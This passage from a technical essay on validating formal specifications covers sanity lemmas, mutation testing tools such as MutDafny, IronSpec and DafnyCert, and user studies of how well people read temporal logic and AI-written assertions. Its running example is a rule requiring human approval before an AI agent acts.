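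But the lemma would also hold for a poor repair. The engineer could have kept Version 4 and required only that the first approval in the log come from a person. An agent acting alone still couldn't do anything, but the repaired rule would permit "approve(person, *a*), approve(agent, *a*), do(agent, *a*), do(agent, *a*)", in which the agent doubles its own permission. A stronger lemma excludes this repair by requiring that a permitted log remain permitted after all the agent's approvals are deleted. Version 5 satisfies this lemma because the agent's approvals never change a balance.

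Both lemmas would hold for a rule that forbade everything, so the engineer must also prove that Version 5 permits some act. An empty log doesn't prove this, because even a rule against all acts permits it. The log "approve(person, *a*), do(agent, *a*)" does, because the approval raises the balance to 1 and the agent may then act. After any permitted log, a person's approval lets the agent act, because the balance is never negative and the approval raises it to at least 1.

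An agent that does nothing also satisfies Version 5, because the rule restricts only performances and a log with no performances cannot break it. A proof that such an agent's software satisfies the rule would succeed, but the pass would be vacuous, like that of a chip that never receives a request. Version 5 describes only what the agent may do, so the company needs a separate requirement if it also wants the agent to carry out the acts that people approve.

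A further check is to prove that Version 5 is equivalent to a second definition. A colleague who has read only the English rule might write that each performance of an act must have its own earlier approval by a person, with no revocation of that act in between. This definition doesn't use a balance, but it permits the same logs as Version 5. The balance is the number of unused approvals since the last revocation, so whenever Version 5 allows a performance, there is an unused approval to pair with it. Conversely, if every performance has its own such approval, at least one approval is unused just before each performance, so the balance is at least 1 and Version 5 allows the performance.

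If the engineer had compared Version 3 with this definition, ignoring the issuers, the proof would have failed on both of Version 3's known faults. One involves a revocation that comes after the act, and the other involves a revocation that cancels only one of two approvals. If the colleague had instead taken a revocation to cancel just one approval, the comparison with Version 5 would also have failed, and the two would have had to discuss what withdrawing approval means.

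### Lemmas that repeat the author's mistake

A sanity lemma checks the specification against its author's expectations, so one misunderstanding can affect both the specification and the lemma, which is Reid's common-mode failure. Agarwal and colleagues describe a contest problem in which each pair of numbers must have no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that only checks that the two numbers are not both even, so it accepts the pair (3, 6). Trying to prove that the specification rejects (3, 6) would fail and expose the mistake. But an author who thinks only even numbers matter would more likely choose a pair such as (4, 6), which the specification rejects, and the successful proof would add confidence in a wrong specification.

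A lemma is more informative when the expectation it tests comes from outside the specification. Watt tried to prove a property that WebAssembly's designers had claimed for their own rules, and the Lean team worked out an exercise whose answer mathematicians already knew. No textbook covers the approval rule, so the expectations have to come from people who know the company and its suppliers.

In Version 5, "person" means anybody who is not the agent, but the engineer may have been thinking only of the agent's owner. If suppliers can log in to the same web pages, a supplier could approve a payment to itself. Version 5 would let the agent pay, and so would the colleague's definition, because the colleague also read "a person" in the English rule without asking which person. All the lemmas would still hold, since none of them distinguishes one person from another.

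## Measuring whether a specification is too weak

Mutation generates possible faults mechanically, whereas a sanity lemma tests for a fault that somebody has thought of. A tool makes many small changes to a program or its specification, one at a time, and reruns the proof after each. Software testers developed the technique to judge their tests, by deliberately putting an error into a program and checking whether any test fails. In verification, the specification takes the place of the tests. The technique needs a program that has already passed verification, so it usually comes later in a project than animation or lemmas.

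### Changing the program

Suppose the company's agent can perform sensitive acts only through a small piece of control software, which keeps a yes-or-no flag for each act:

```
when a person approves a:    approved[a] := true
when anyone revokes a:       approved[a] := false
when the agent requests a:   if approved[a] {
                               approved[a] := false
                               perform a
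                             }
```

This software satisfies both Version 2 of the approval rule, which ignores revocations, and Version 5. A mutation tool might try these changes:

| Change to the software | Proof against Version 2 | Proof against Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the line about revocation | Succeeds | Fails |
| Perform the act just before clearing the flag | Succeeds | Succeeds |
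| Replace the condition "approved[a]" with "false" | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Testers call a changed program a mutant, and say it survives if nothing detects the change. The mutant without the revocation line survives under Version 2, so the engineer learns that Version 2 places no useful constraint on withdrawal, without anyone having to think of withdrawal first. The mutant that performs the act before clearing the flag is a false alarm because it produces the same logs as the original, assuming nothing can interrupt it between the two steps. Testers call such a mutant equivalent. The last mutant behaves differently from the original because it never performs any act, but Version 5 is meant to allow that.

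In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) describe a tool that makes 40 kinds of change to Dafny programs. They took 30 from mutation tools for other languages and derived the other 10 from corrections Dafny programmers made to their own code. One of their examples is the common-elements exercise whose specification Lahiri also found too weak. Dafny still verifies the program after the tool deletes the few lines that add an element to the result.

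They ran the tool on 794 programs and generated 118,458 mutants. On average, a program's specification ruled out 82% of its mutants, but 30,459 mutants survived in total. Nearly two-thirds of the survivors were changes to parts of programs without any postcondition. From the rest, the researchers picked 24 files at random and examined all 284 survivors by hand, which took one person eight hours:

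| What the survivor turned out to be | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Evidence of a weak specification | 77 |
| Equivalent to the original program | 157 |
| Unclear | 50 |

The 77 useful survivors came from five weak specifications. One was for inserting a number into a search tree, a structure that keeps its entries in order. It required the result to be a valid search tree but didn't require it to contain the new number, so a program that left the tree unchanged would pass. Five weak specifications in 24 files is a lot, but the files were short, and language models had written four of the five programs.

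Redundancy can also cause a false alarm. If the control software checked the flag twice, a tool could delete either check and the proof would still succeed because of the other. Someone might conclude that the rule doesn't depend on these checks, though the agent could act without approval if both were gone. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) discusses this problem in hardware checking, where engineers call a part of a system covered if changing it makes the specification fail.

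Companies also use program mutation. Engineers use Certora's *Gambit* to generate altered smart contracts and see whether their specifications catch the changes. Goldweber and colleagues trace Certora's interest in testing specifications to the Notional bug. A check that cannot be false, like Notional's, passes for every altered contract, so running it by itself on a few of them should expose it quickly. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) treats a successful proof as insufficient evidence that AI agents have captured eligibility rules in Dafny. It therefore also alters the eligibility conditions and flags any specification that doesn't adequately distinguish the altered versions.

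### Changing the specification

A developer can also leave the program unchanged and tighten the specification. If the old proof still succeeds, the original specification allows behaviour that the program never exhibits, and the developer has to decide whether anybody wants that behaviour.

In Version 5, an approval by a person raises the balance by 1. A tool might change this so that the approval sets the balance to 1. The new rule is stricter, because two approvals in a row now permit only one performance. The control software still satisfies it, since setting a flag twice has the same effect as setting it once. The original and altered rules differ on logs such as this:

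```
approve(person, a), approve(person, a), do(agent, a), do(agent, a)
```

This can happen when someone presses the button twice on a slow page. If staff never mean to approve the same payment twice, Version 5 is too weak, and a later version of the software could pay twice without violating it. If they sometimes do, the survivor is a false alarm about the rule, though it still shows that the present software ignores the second approval.

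IronSpec, the framework that Goldweber and colleagues built, automates this for Dafny. It changes one operator or name at a time, for instance by replacing "at most" with "less than", and then discards the changes that could not reveal anything:

1. It tries to prove that the altered specification is equivalent to the original or weaker. If it is, the old proof would succeed anyway.
2. It checks whether the change has made the specification vacuous.
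3. It reruns the whole proof and keeps the change only if the proof succeeds.

The tool then groups the survivors by strength and shows the developer only the strongest in each group. For preconditions, it instead looks for weaker conditions under which the proof still succeeds, since the usual fault in a precondition is that it is too strong.

Goldweber and colleagues chose to mutate specifications rather than programs because specifications are shorter, so there are fewer changes to try. A tool can also often determine automatically which of two conditions is stricter, but comparing two programs this way is much harder. The method misses errors that the program and the specification share. For example, if the specification allows a second payment after a double click and the program makes one, the program fails the stricter rule that forbids it, so the developer sees no warning.

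Researchers had studied both directions before, particularly for hardware. Beer's vacuity test mutates a specification by replacing part of a property with something impossible. Kupferman, Li and Seshia (2008), in *A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance*, treated changes to specifications and circuits in one theory.

### Ten bugs in six verified systems

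Besides mutation, IronSpec includes a method of writing spec-testing proofs and an automatic sanity checker. The checker analyzes the specification without running a proof. It gives its most serious warning if no postcondition mentions the output, or if none mentions the input, as in the faulty sorting specification that only requires ascending order. It gives a milder warning if the postconditions cover only part of the output.

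Goldweber and colleagues tried IronSpec on 14 specifications. They had written six of them themselves and planted faults in these, and two more came from another group's study of faulty specifications. The other six belonged to real, open-source verified systems. IronSpec led to ten bugs, at least one in each real system, and the systems' developers confirmed all ten:

| System | Bugs | Source of the first hint |
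|---|---|---|
| TrueSat, a solver for logical formulas | 2 | Sanity checker |
| A model of the Ethereum 2.0 blockchain | 1 | Sanity checker |
| Amazon's encryption library for Dafny | 2 | Sanity checker |
| QBFT, a protocol for agreeing on new blocks | 3 | Spec-testing proofs |
| DVT, which lets several machines act as one Ethereum validator | 1 | Mutation |
| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | Mutation |

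One of the bugs in Amazon's library concerned *Encrypt*, the method that an application calls to encrypt a message. Its output is a record with several fields, and the sanity checker warned that the postconditions covered only some of them. *Encrypt* relies on smaller methods that have their own specifications, but their guarantees were not visible from outside. To confirm the fault, the researchers replaced the body of *Encrypt* with code that returns a single zero byte for every message, and the proof still succeeded. Amazon's own code appeared to be correct, so the weakness would have mattered only if a later change had introduced an error. *Decrypt* had the same weakness.

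IronSpec found the daisy-nfsd bug by tightening the specification. It tried 154 changes to the operations for reading a file's attributes and for writing to a file, and four survived. All four pointed to the same gap. The specification allowed a server that answers every such request with an error. This resembles the control software that never lets the agent act, except that a file server has to do something to be useful. The developers already knew about the gap. Goldweber and colleagues, who did not know the system, needed one to two hours to find and confirm it.

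The QBFT specification includes a model of an attacker who controls some of the machines. One constraint on the attacker was too strong, because it let the attacker copy signatures only from certain types of message. Another was too weak and let the attacker send blocks that appeared to carry honest machines' signatures. The first fault hid the second until researchers removed the restriction on copying. The safety proof then failed, and they constructed an attack that broke the protocol's guarantee.

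Across all 14 specifications, 61 mutations survived. Goldweber and colleagues count 13 of these as false alarms, all among the 25 survivors from the real systems. Eleven of the 13 came from tightening QBFT's attacker model, where a survivor usually means little because a proof that holds against a strong attacker also holds against a weaker one. Some of these survivors were still useful. They showed that the proof would succeed even if the attacker did nothing, which prompted the researchers to test the attacker model more closely. Mutation testing is also slow for large systems. Mutating parts of QBFT and DVT took between 80 and 191 minutes each on a cluster of 21 servers, mostly because the tool has to rerun long proofs.

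### Counting the outputs that a specification allows

A surviving mutant is only a hint that a specification is too weak, and the share of mutants that the specification rejects is a rough measure of its strength. In *SpecSyn* (2026), a language model keeps rewriting a specification until the specification rejects enough mutants. According to that paper, specification strength has no rigorous definition. Later that year, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) proposed one in *DafnyCert* for programs that turn an input into an output.

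Call an input *x* valid if it meets the precondition, and let A(*x*) be the set of outputs that the postcondition allows for *x*. A specification is then:

- **strong** if there is at least one valid input and A(*x*) contains exactly one output for every valid *x*;
- **weak** if A(*x*) contains more than one output for some valid *x*;
- **infeasible** if A(*x*) is empty for some valid *x*;
- **vacuous** if there are no valid inputs.

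The outputs include any changes that the program makes to stored data. The faulty sorting specifications illustrate the definitions:

| Specification | Allowed outputs for [2, 1] | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Every ascending list | Weak |
| It is also the same multiset as the input | Only [1, 2] | Strong |
| It is in ascending order and equal to the input as a sequence | None | Infeasible |
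| Any of these, but the input must have fewer than zero elements | Not applicable, as [2, 1] is not valid | Vacuous |

A specification can be both weak and infeasible if it allows two outputs for one input and none for another. But no program can pass verification against an infeasible specification, so for a verified program the question is usually whether the specification is weak or strong.

### Two kinds of certificate

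Silva and colleagues back every verdict with a certificate, a Dafny file that anyone can check again. The certificate of strength calls the program twice on the same input and requires a proof that the two results are equal. For a method *Max* that returns the larger of two numbers, a simplified version looks like this:

```
method CallTwice(a: int, b: int) returns (first: int, second: int)
  ensures first == second
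{
  first := Max(a, b);
  second := Max(a, b);
}
```

Dafny may fail to prove that the two results are equal, because it verifies a call using only the method's specification and ignores the code inside. Suppose the specification of *Max* only requires the result to be at least *a*. For the inputs 3 and 5, it allows the results to be 5 and 9, so the proof fails. If the specification requires the result to be at least *a*, at least *b* and equal to one of them, both results must be 5. The same reasoning works for every input, so the proof succeeds and the specification is strong.

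The two-call check builds on *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025), which compared the program's output with an arbitrary value that meets the specification. In Silva and colleagues' experiments, the earlier check classified 453 specifications as strong, while the two-call version, which supports more of Dafny's features, certified 515.

As with spec-testing proofs, a failed proof may only mean that Dafny needs a hint. The certificate of weakness therefore contains a second program and an input. Dafny proves that both programs meet the specification, then runs them on that input. If the outputs differ, A(*x*) contains at least two members for that input.

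One method in the experiments takes the heights of a ladder's existing rungs and the longest step a person can climb, and returns the smallest number of rungs that must be added to reach the top. Its only postcondition is that the result is not negative. DafnyCert, the team's tool, replaced the method's body with one line that returns 0, and Dafny verified it. The tool then tried a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1. The original program returns 462, because the ladder needs new rungs at every height from 1 to 462, while the replacement returns 0. The collection the method came from had labelled this specification strong.

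To find such pairs, DafnyCert generates mutants with MutDafny and runs the survivors on random inputs that meet the precondition. Equivalent mutants cause no false alarms because they never give a different output. The researchers also added nine new kinds of change. The most productive one replaces a method's entire body with default results such as 0 or an empty list. This change alone exposed 69% of a sample of 431 weak specifications, using under 1% of the mutants that the full set would generate.

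### The disputed labels

Silva and colleagues applied DafnyCert to 3,910 verified methods from two collections of programming exercises, VeriEquivBench and Dafny-Synthesis:

| Verdict | Methods | Certified automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 587 | 515 |
| Weak | 3,323 | 3,055 |

The researchers completed four of the remaining certificates by hand, and an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 5 completed the other 336 for about $90. Nobody has to trust the agent, because every certificate must pass a separate checker that relies on Dafny.

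Much of VeriEquivBench consists of specifications that its creators knew to be incomplete, so the 85% that turned out to be weak is not a good estimate of the rate in verified software.

For 324 of the methods without an automatic certificate, the tool could still calculate the share of mutants that the specification rejected. Requiring a perfect score was a poor test of strength. Of the 72 strong specifications in this group, 61 scored below 100%, which the researchers attribute to equivalent mutants, while 21 weak specifications rejected every mutant. A threshold of 83% would have separated strong specifications from weak ones much better, but the researchers could find it only because they already knew which were which.

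The certificates contradicted the collections' labels for 638 methods, or 16.3%. VeriEquivBench labels whole files, which may contain several methods, so the fairest comparison uses files with only one method. In these files, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak.

Most of these labels were wrong because they recorded which step produced a specification, and nobody had measured its strength. For each exercise, a language model first translated the English description into a specification, which received the label "strong". The model then wrote a program that Dafny could verify, and the specification in that program received the label "weak". The researchers examined ten specifications labelled "weak" that had a certificate of strength, and all ten matched their exercises. In five of these cases, the supposedly strong counterpart had no postcondition. The experiment left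 out methods that Dafny could not verify. An undemanding specification is easier to verify, so the 252 probably overstate how often the "strong" label is wrong in the whole collection.

People had labelled the specifications in Dafny-Synthesis by comparing each one with its exercise. Their labels were better, but the certificates still contradicted 20 of the 218, and in 19 of these the annotators had called a weak specification strong. As with the wrong labels that Lahiri's examples exposed, the annotators seem to have checked that a specification's requirements were correct but overlooked missing ones.

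A certificate of weakness refutes a "strong" label only if the exercise has a single right answer for each input. Most of these exercises probably do, but if an exercise asks for any one of several solutions, a specification that accepts them all is correct even though it is weak by definition.

### Where a single output is the wrong target

The definition of strength assumes that programs are deterministic, that is, they always give the same output for the same input. A program that picks a random password gives a different output on each run, so two different outputs would not show that the programs differ. Silva and colleagues leave such programs out. Their methods also came from short exercises, and they expect industrial code to be harder.

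A strong specification can also be wrong. The one disputed "weak" label in Dafny-Synthesis belonged to a specification that allowed exactly one output for each input, but not the one the exercise asked for. The sorting specification that accepts only inputs already in order also counts as strong, because it allows exactly one output for each valid input.

Many specifications allow several outputs on purpose. Fuchs's sorting specification allowed both orders for records with the same number, and requiring one order would rule out some good programs. Safety rules usually leave much more open. Under Version 5 of the approval rule, once a person has approved a payment, the agent may pay now, wait, or do something else that needs no approval. If we treat the log so far as the input and the agent's next move as the output, Version 5 is weak, and the software that never performs any act would serve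 as the second program in a certificate.

To make Version 5 strong, the company would have to prescribe every move, which would leave little need for an agent. For a rule like this, mutation is more useful than a certificate because each survivor is a concrete program that a person can judge. Under Version 2, software that ignores revocations and software that never acts both survive. A tool reports them the same way, and a person has to recognise that only the first is dangerous.

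## How well people read formal specifications

Somebody has to read the specification, whatever tools an engineer uses. Developers of verified systems assume that experts can read one correctly when they argue that it is short enough to check by eye. Researchers have seldom tested that assumption. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, explainable or transparent. Temporal logic is a family of notations for statements about how things change over time. They found 25 papers that claimed people could understand such specifications, none of which had tested the claim on anyone except the papers' own authors.

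### Judging what a set of rules allows

Siu and colleagues tested 62 adults. They recruited members of the general public through a participant pool at MIT and invited formal-methods research groups by email. Thirteen of the 62 counted as familiar with formal methods.

Participants looked at a small grid on which a blue agent had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never moved. Next to it was a set of rules for the blue agent in signal temporal logic (STL). An STL rule might state that the agent must be in a certain region at some moment between steps 5 and 10. After a tutorial and practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases and chose one of three answers for each:

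- Every route that obeys the rules wins the game.
- No route obeys the rules.
- Some route that obeys the rules loses the game.

Rules that no route can obey are unsatisfiable, and rules that let the agent lose are too weak. Software specifications can have the same faults, but in this study each question had a definite right answer, and the researchers paid participants for correct answers.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, and individual scores varied a lot. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%, but always answering "every route wins" would have scored about 50%, because half of the rule sets were valid.

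Participants tended to judge rules valid even when the rules allowed a loss. They were right significantly more often than wrong about valid rules, but wrong more often than right, by an even larger margin, about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, and suggest that people may look for one winning route and stop when they find it. Suppose the rules require the agent to reach the flag by step 10 and be home by step 20, but don't require it to avoid the red agents. A reader who traces a safe route has shown only that the rules permit a win. To find the fault, the reader has to look for a route that obeys the rules and runs into a red agent.

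Rule length, from 17 to 49 symbols, made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were very confident, and equally so whether right or wrong.

### Practice with examples

If readers stop at the first winning route, having them work through examples before answering might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, with 55 people and a similar game. Each participant only had to say whether each of ten sets of rules guaranteed a win.

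A control group answered without drawing anything. Two other groups had to draw routes on the grid before answering. They needed three winning routes that obeyed the rules to answer "valid", or one losing route that obeyed them to answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program rejected any route that broke the rules.

| Group | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Control | 62% |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% |
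| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% |

The differences are not statistically significant. Each group had only about 15 people in the main analysis, so a real gain of ten percentage points could have gone unnoticed. Participants in the feedback group could also give up after three failed routes. The researchers counted giving up as a wrong answer, which may have lowered that group's score. The overall average of 65% can't be compared with the 45% in the earlier study, because guessing between two answers gives 50%.

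The exercise may have helped little because three winning routes are weak evidence that the rules guarantee a win. Rules that are too weak usually allow plenty of winning routes too. A single losing route that the rules allow would show that they are too weak, but the participant had to think of that route, because the program only checked routes that somebody had drawn.

### Common misreadings

Some mistakes come from misunderstanding the notation. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes endless sequences of states using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Two of the researchers had attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed it.

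One study of the mistakes people make with linear temporal logic (LTL) ran for two years. A first round with 90 students collected likely mistakes, and later rounds counted how often they occurred among 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 more students. The questions were about simple devices, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
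|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Translating English into a formula | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

Reading was easier than writing, but one operator caused trouble throughout. Consider this formula:

```
Red until Green
```

It is true if the green light comes on at some point and the red light is on at every step before that. It can be checked against particular sequences:

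| What the lights do | Is the formula true? | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Red for two steps, then Green alone | Yes | |
| Red for two steps, then Red and Green together | Yes | "No, because Red has to go off" |
| Red for ever, and Green never | No | "Yes, because Red stays on" |

About half of the 57 students, 9 of the 11 and two of the researchers showed signs of the mistake about Green never coming on. The mistake is natural because the everyday word "until" often leaves open whether the awaited event will happen. Translating the formula into English can hide the error, because someone can write "Red is on until Green is on", a reasonable translation, with either meaning in mind. Greenman and colleagues therefore added questions about specific sequences.

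The same mistake could affect the approval rule. An engineer might write, for an act *a*:

```
(not do(a)) until approve(person, a)
```

A reader who makes the common mistake takes the formula to mean only that the agent must not perform *a* before a person has approved it. But the formula also requires that a person eventually approve *a*. If the owner never approves the payment, the log violates the formula even though the agent did nothing wrong. Like Version 1, the formula is also too weak, because it sets no limits after the first approval.

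Another common mistake was to assume that a formula without the word "always" applies at every step. For example, one formula meant only that if Red is on at the first step, it will be on three steps later. Four of the researchers and four of the 11 students misread it, typically as a rule about every time Red is on. When people wrote formulas, the most common mistake was to leave out an "always" that the English sentence required. An author can therefore omit the word and a reviewer can assume it, so both believe the rule applies at every step when the tool will check it only at the first.

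Similar findings about the specification language Z go back to the 1990s. *Evaluating formal specifications* (Vinter, 1998) tested whether people make the same errors with formal logic as with everyday language. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, trained computer scientists did not always reason logically about Z, and tended to treat a case as relevant because it used the same words as the rule. Suppose the rule is "if a payment exceeds $1,000, then a manager has approved it." Someone with this bias would examine the approved payments, though none can break the rule, and might overlook an unapproved payment of unknown size. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

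Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) were more optimistic in *Formal Specification Comprehension*. They tested 25 students who had studied Z for about two months:

| What the questions tested | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Mathematical symbols | 89% |
| "If…then" statements | 79% |
| Operations described incompletely | 63% |

Students answered 83% of questions correctly for a single "if…then", but only 66% when one was nested inside another. The researchers concluded that people can understand specifications after modest training, and that Vinter's findings do not necessarily hold. Siu and colleagues object that the students did best at recognising symbols and much worse when they had to do more than recall a meaning. All the students were also in the middle of a course on the subject.

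The incomplete operations are the most worrying for validation. If a Z operation changes the state without mentioning a variable, that variable may take any value afterwards. In most programming languages it would stay the same, and Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think the students read the specifications as if they were programs. In Version 5 of the approval rule, the line about revocation says that balance(*a*) becomes 0 and does not mention balance(*b*). Someone reading the line as a program would take balance(*b*) to be unchanged, but the same line in a Z operation would allow a revocation of one payment to create a hundred approvals for another.

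### Judging assertions written by AI

People can read assertions in a programming language they know without learning a new notation. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. For each of ten short functions, participants saw an English description, code they were to assume was correct, and a postcondition written as a Python assertion, and judged whether the assertion correctly described the function. The experiment used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion.

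Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions, and for both right and wrong judgements. A team therefore can't find the wrong judgements by asking reviewers which ones they are unsure about.

The gap was largest for a function that returns the common elements of two lists in sorted order without duplicates. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

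The "correct" assertion for this function is too weak. It requires the returned elements to be in both lists, in order and without repetition, so it always accepts an empty list. Lahiri had found the same gap in a Dafny specification for a similar exercise. The experiment counted an assertion as "incorrect" if it rejected at least one right answer, meaning it was too strong. To measure whether people notice weakness, the researchers asked participants to rate how completely each assertion described its function. These ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with how many faulty programs the assertion could detect. Siu and colleagues' participants overlooked rules that were too weak, so readers seem to accept both kinds of fault too easily.

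Interviews with ten more programmers, who talked through five assertions each, suggest some reasons why. They did best when they could match parts of the assertion to parts of the description. One participant, for instance, noticed that a requirement about integers was missing. When participants judged an assertion wrong, they had usually tried an example that broke it, but in 14 of these 18 cases they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. Readers who don't suspect a fault may never try an example. Participants in the main experiment spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they missed.

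GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, wrote the assertions. The researchers expect their results to carry over to newer models because they studied human understanding, not the models' ability. That is plausible, but newer models probably make fewer mistakes, and the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining ones are easier or harder to see. Half of the assertions in the experiment were incorrect, and people who meet a mistake only occasionally might look less carefully.

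### Explanations in English

The experiments give little evidence that adding an English explanation to a formula helps people understand it, though current AI models write such explanations readily. Siu and colleagues showed some of their rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

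Kaufman and Murali varied the comment that accompanied each assertion. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, and others added a constraint, left one out or did both. Some assertions had no comment. Comments did not improve accuracy overall, and even exact comments were not significantly better than none. Participants took longer with an exact comment, about 115 seconds instead of 94, presumably because they compared it with the code.

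Comments that left out a constraint were worse than exact ones. Participants were right 54% of the time with these comments and 63% with no comment, though the researchers call that comparison anecdotal. Participants were also more confident with these comments, at 4.25 instead of 3.99. A simplified explanation may make readers feel they have understood an assertion when they have only understood the explanation.

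English words inside the notation can also mislead readers. Greenman and colleagues taught with Electrum, an extension of Alloy that replaces LTL's single-letter operators with words. Students misread "after", which refers to the next state, because of its everyday meaning. The instructors renamed it "next_state", which seems to have helped.

### One reader and 100 clauses

Suppose an AI system writes a specification with 100 clauses, 5 of them wrong, and a programmer like those in Kaufman and Murali's experiment reads it. The programmer catches 49% of the wrong clauses and accepts 74% of the right ones. On average, this gives:

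| | Wrong clauses | Right clauses | Share that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Flagged by the reader | 2.45 | 24.8 | 9% |
| Accepted by the reader | 2.55 | 70.2 | 3.5% |

The reader flags about 27 clauses, but only about one in eleven of them is wrong. Of the clauses the reader accepts, 3.5% are still wrong, down only from 5% before the review. Flagging 27 clauses at random would catch about 1.4 wrong ones, so the reader's judgement catches roughly one more.

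The result depends mainly on how many wrong clauses the reader catches. A reader who never flagged a correct clause but missed half the wrong ones would save a lot of work, but 2.6% of the accepted clauses would still be wrong. If each judgement is independent, the chance of catching all five wrong clauses is 0.49 to the fifth power, or about 3%, and one remaining fault may make a proof worthless.

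The calculation assumes that the programmer judges the hundredth clause as carefully as the first. Participants spent an average of 133.5 seconds on each question, and at that pace 100 clauses would take about 3.7 hours. In a pilot study, participants began to lose attention after ten questions. The calculation also leaves out missing clauses. IronFleet's specification did not require exactly-once execution, and reading it clause by clause would not have revealed the omission.

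### How far the results carry over

These were short tasks with little at stake. Kaufman and Murali's participants received a $12 gift card and typically spent about two minutes on each assertion. A company about to let software make payments could allow far more time. Successful readers took longer, so more time may help, though people who suspected a fault may have spent the extra time confirming it. The material was also much easier than a real specification. The functions were programming exercises whose behaviour a single assertion can mostly capture, and the opponents in the game stood still. Kaufman and Murali expect more complex code to make the problem worse.

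Few participants were experts, but experience helped in some of the studies. In addition to Vinter's finding about years of practice, Greenman and colleagues found that researchers made fewer mistakes than students, though the researchers also received clearer versions of some questions. The researchers still got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong, even though these were short formulas about three lights. In Siu and colleagues' study, familiarity with formal methods was only modestly correlated with the score, at 0.28. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill or practice in writing assertions made a difference. Perhaps long use of a notation protects people from misreading it but does not train them to look for faults. Siu and colleagues point out that formal-methods experts seldom check rules by hand, and suggest borrowing training from auditing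 and quality assurance, where people practise finding ways to break rules.

A stronger objection is that engineers in practice have tools. Siu and colleagues' participants had to imagine a losing route, whereas an engineer with an animator or a counterexample finder can use it to find one. Hurley and colleagues gave participants a tool, but it only checked routes they had already thought of. TiCoder selected the examples for people to judge, and its users did much better than people without it. Choosing the right example for people may therefore help them more than checking the examples they think of.

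But a tool can only find a losing route if somebody has defined losing. This is easy in a game, where a few lines of code can describe a win. For the approval rule, the definition would have to cover every payment the owner would not want, which is what the specification was meant to capture. An engineer can still use a tool to generate examples of what the rule allows and judge them one at a time, as in animation. These experiments did not measure how many faults people would catch that way.

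### What remains unmeasured

Nobody in these experiments spent several days reviewing the specification of a whole system, with all the definitions it depends on. Nobody read Dafny, Verus or Lean either, the languages used for much current verification. One set of questions in *SaltBench* (2026) tested an AI model, but no people, on whether a given output met a task's Lean specification. The model answered 137 of 138 correctly, and the remaining answer could not be scored. The questions were too easy to show whether one style of Lean is clearer than another.

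Proposals to reorganise software development already depend on people reading specifications well. In *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, Hickey (2026) proposes that AI agents write both the code and the proofs, while engineers review only the specifications, once these have been automatically checked for vacuity and weakness. He estimates that this would cut the human attention needed for review by more than 90%. He also favours a logic that removes some of the clutter Lean specifications can contain, but acknowledges that nobody has measured whether people find it easier to read.

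Hickey has planned an experiment to test how well people read formal specifications. It uses five specifications, each written in Lean, in a second logic and in ordinary mathematical notation. An independent person will confirm that the Lean and second-logic versions state the same property. Software engineers who know neither Lean nor the second logic will answer questions about the specifications, and so will AI models. Some of the questions will have no answer in the specification. Another specification will contain one deliberately wrong clause, to detect readers who answer from memory instead of from the text.

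## Independent review by people and AI systems

The experiments on reading tested people who worked alone. Teams that review specifications usually divide the work, so that one member can notice what another misses. In a formal inspection, which Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in the 1970s, a moderator, not the author, runs the meeting, and one participant paraphrases the document aloud. The paraphrase shows how that participant interpreted the text, so anyone who understood it differently can object.

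Reviewers can also work from a checklist. Readers tend to accept specifications too easily, so the useful questions send them looking for a failure. Some questions suit a person who knows the notation, and others suit a person who knows the subject:

| Question | Who is better placed to answer |
|---|---|
| Which trivial program would pass? | Logic expert |
| What does the notation do with zero, an empty list or a missing value? | Logic expert |
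| What does each term refer to in the world? | Domain expert |
| Which exceptions does everybody in the field leave unsaid? | Domain expert |

A logic expert knows that 2 − 3 = 0 in Lean's natural numbers, but may not know that a flight guidance system has two halves and that the inactive one ignores the heading switch.

A team can also have a second person independently write a specification from the same English description, then try to prove the two equivalent, as with the colleague's definition of the approval rule. Sosso and colleagues used AI systems to write the second version when they found 80 arguably wrong specifications in CLEVER.

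### Four readings of a space station requirement

In the 1990s, NASA had an outside contractor check the software requirements for the International Space Station while the developers were still writing them. In this practice, called independent verification and validation, the contractor reports to the customer rather than the developer. *Formal Methods for V&V of partial specifications* (Easterbrook and Callahan, 1997) describes two experiments from this work.

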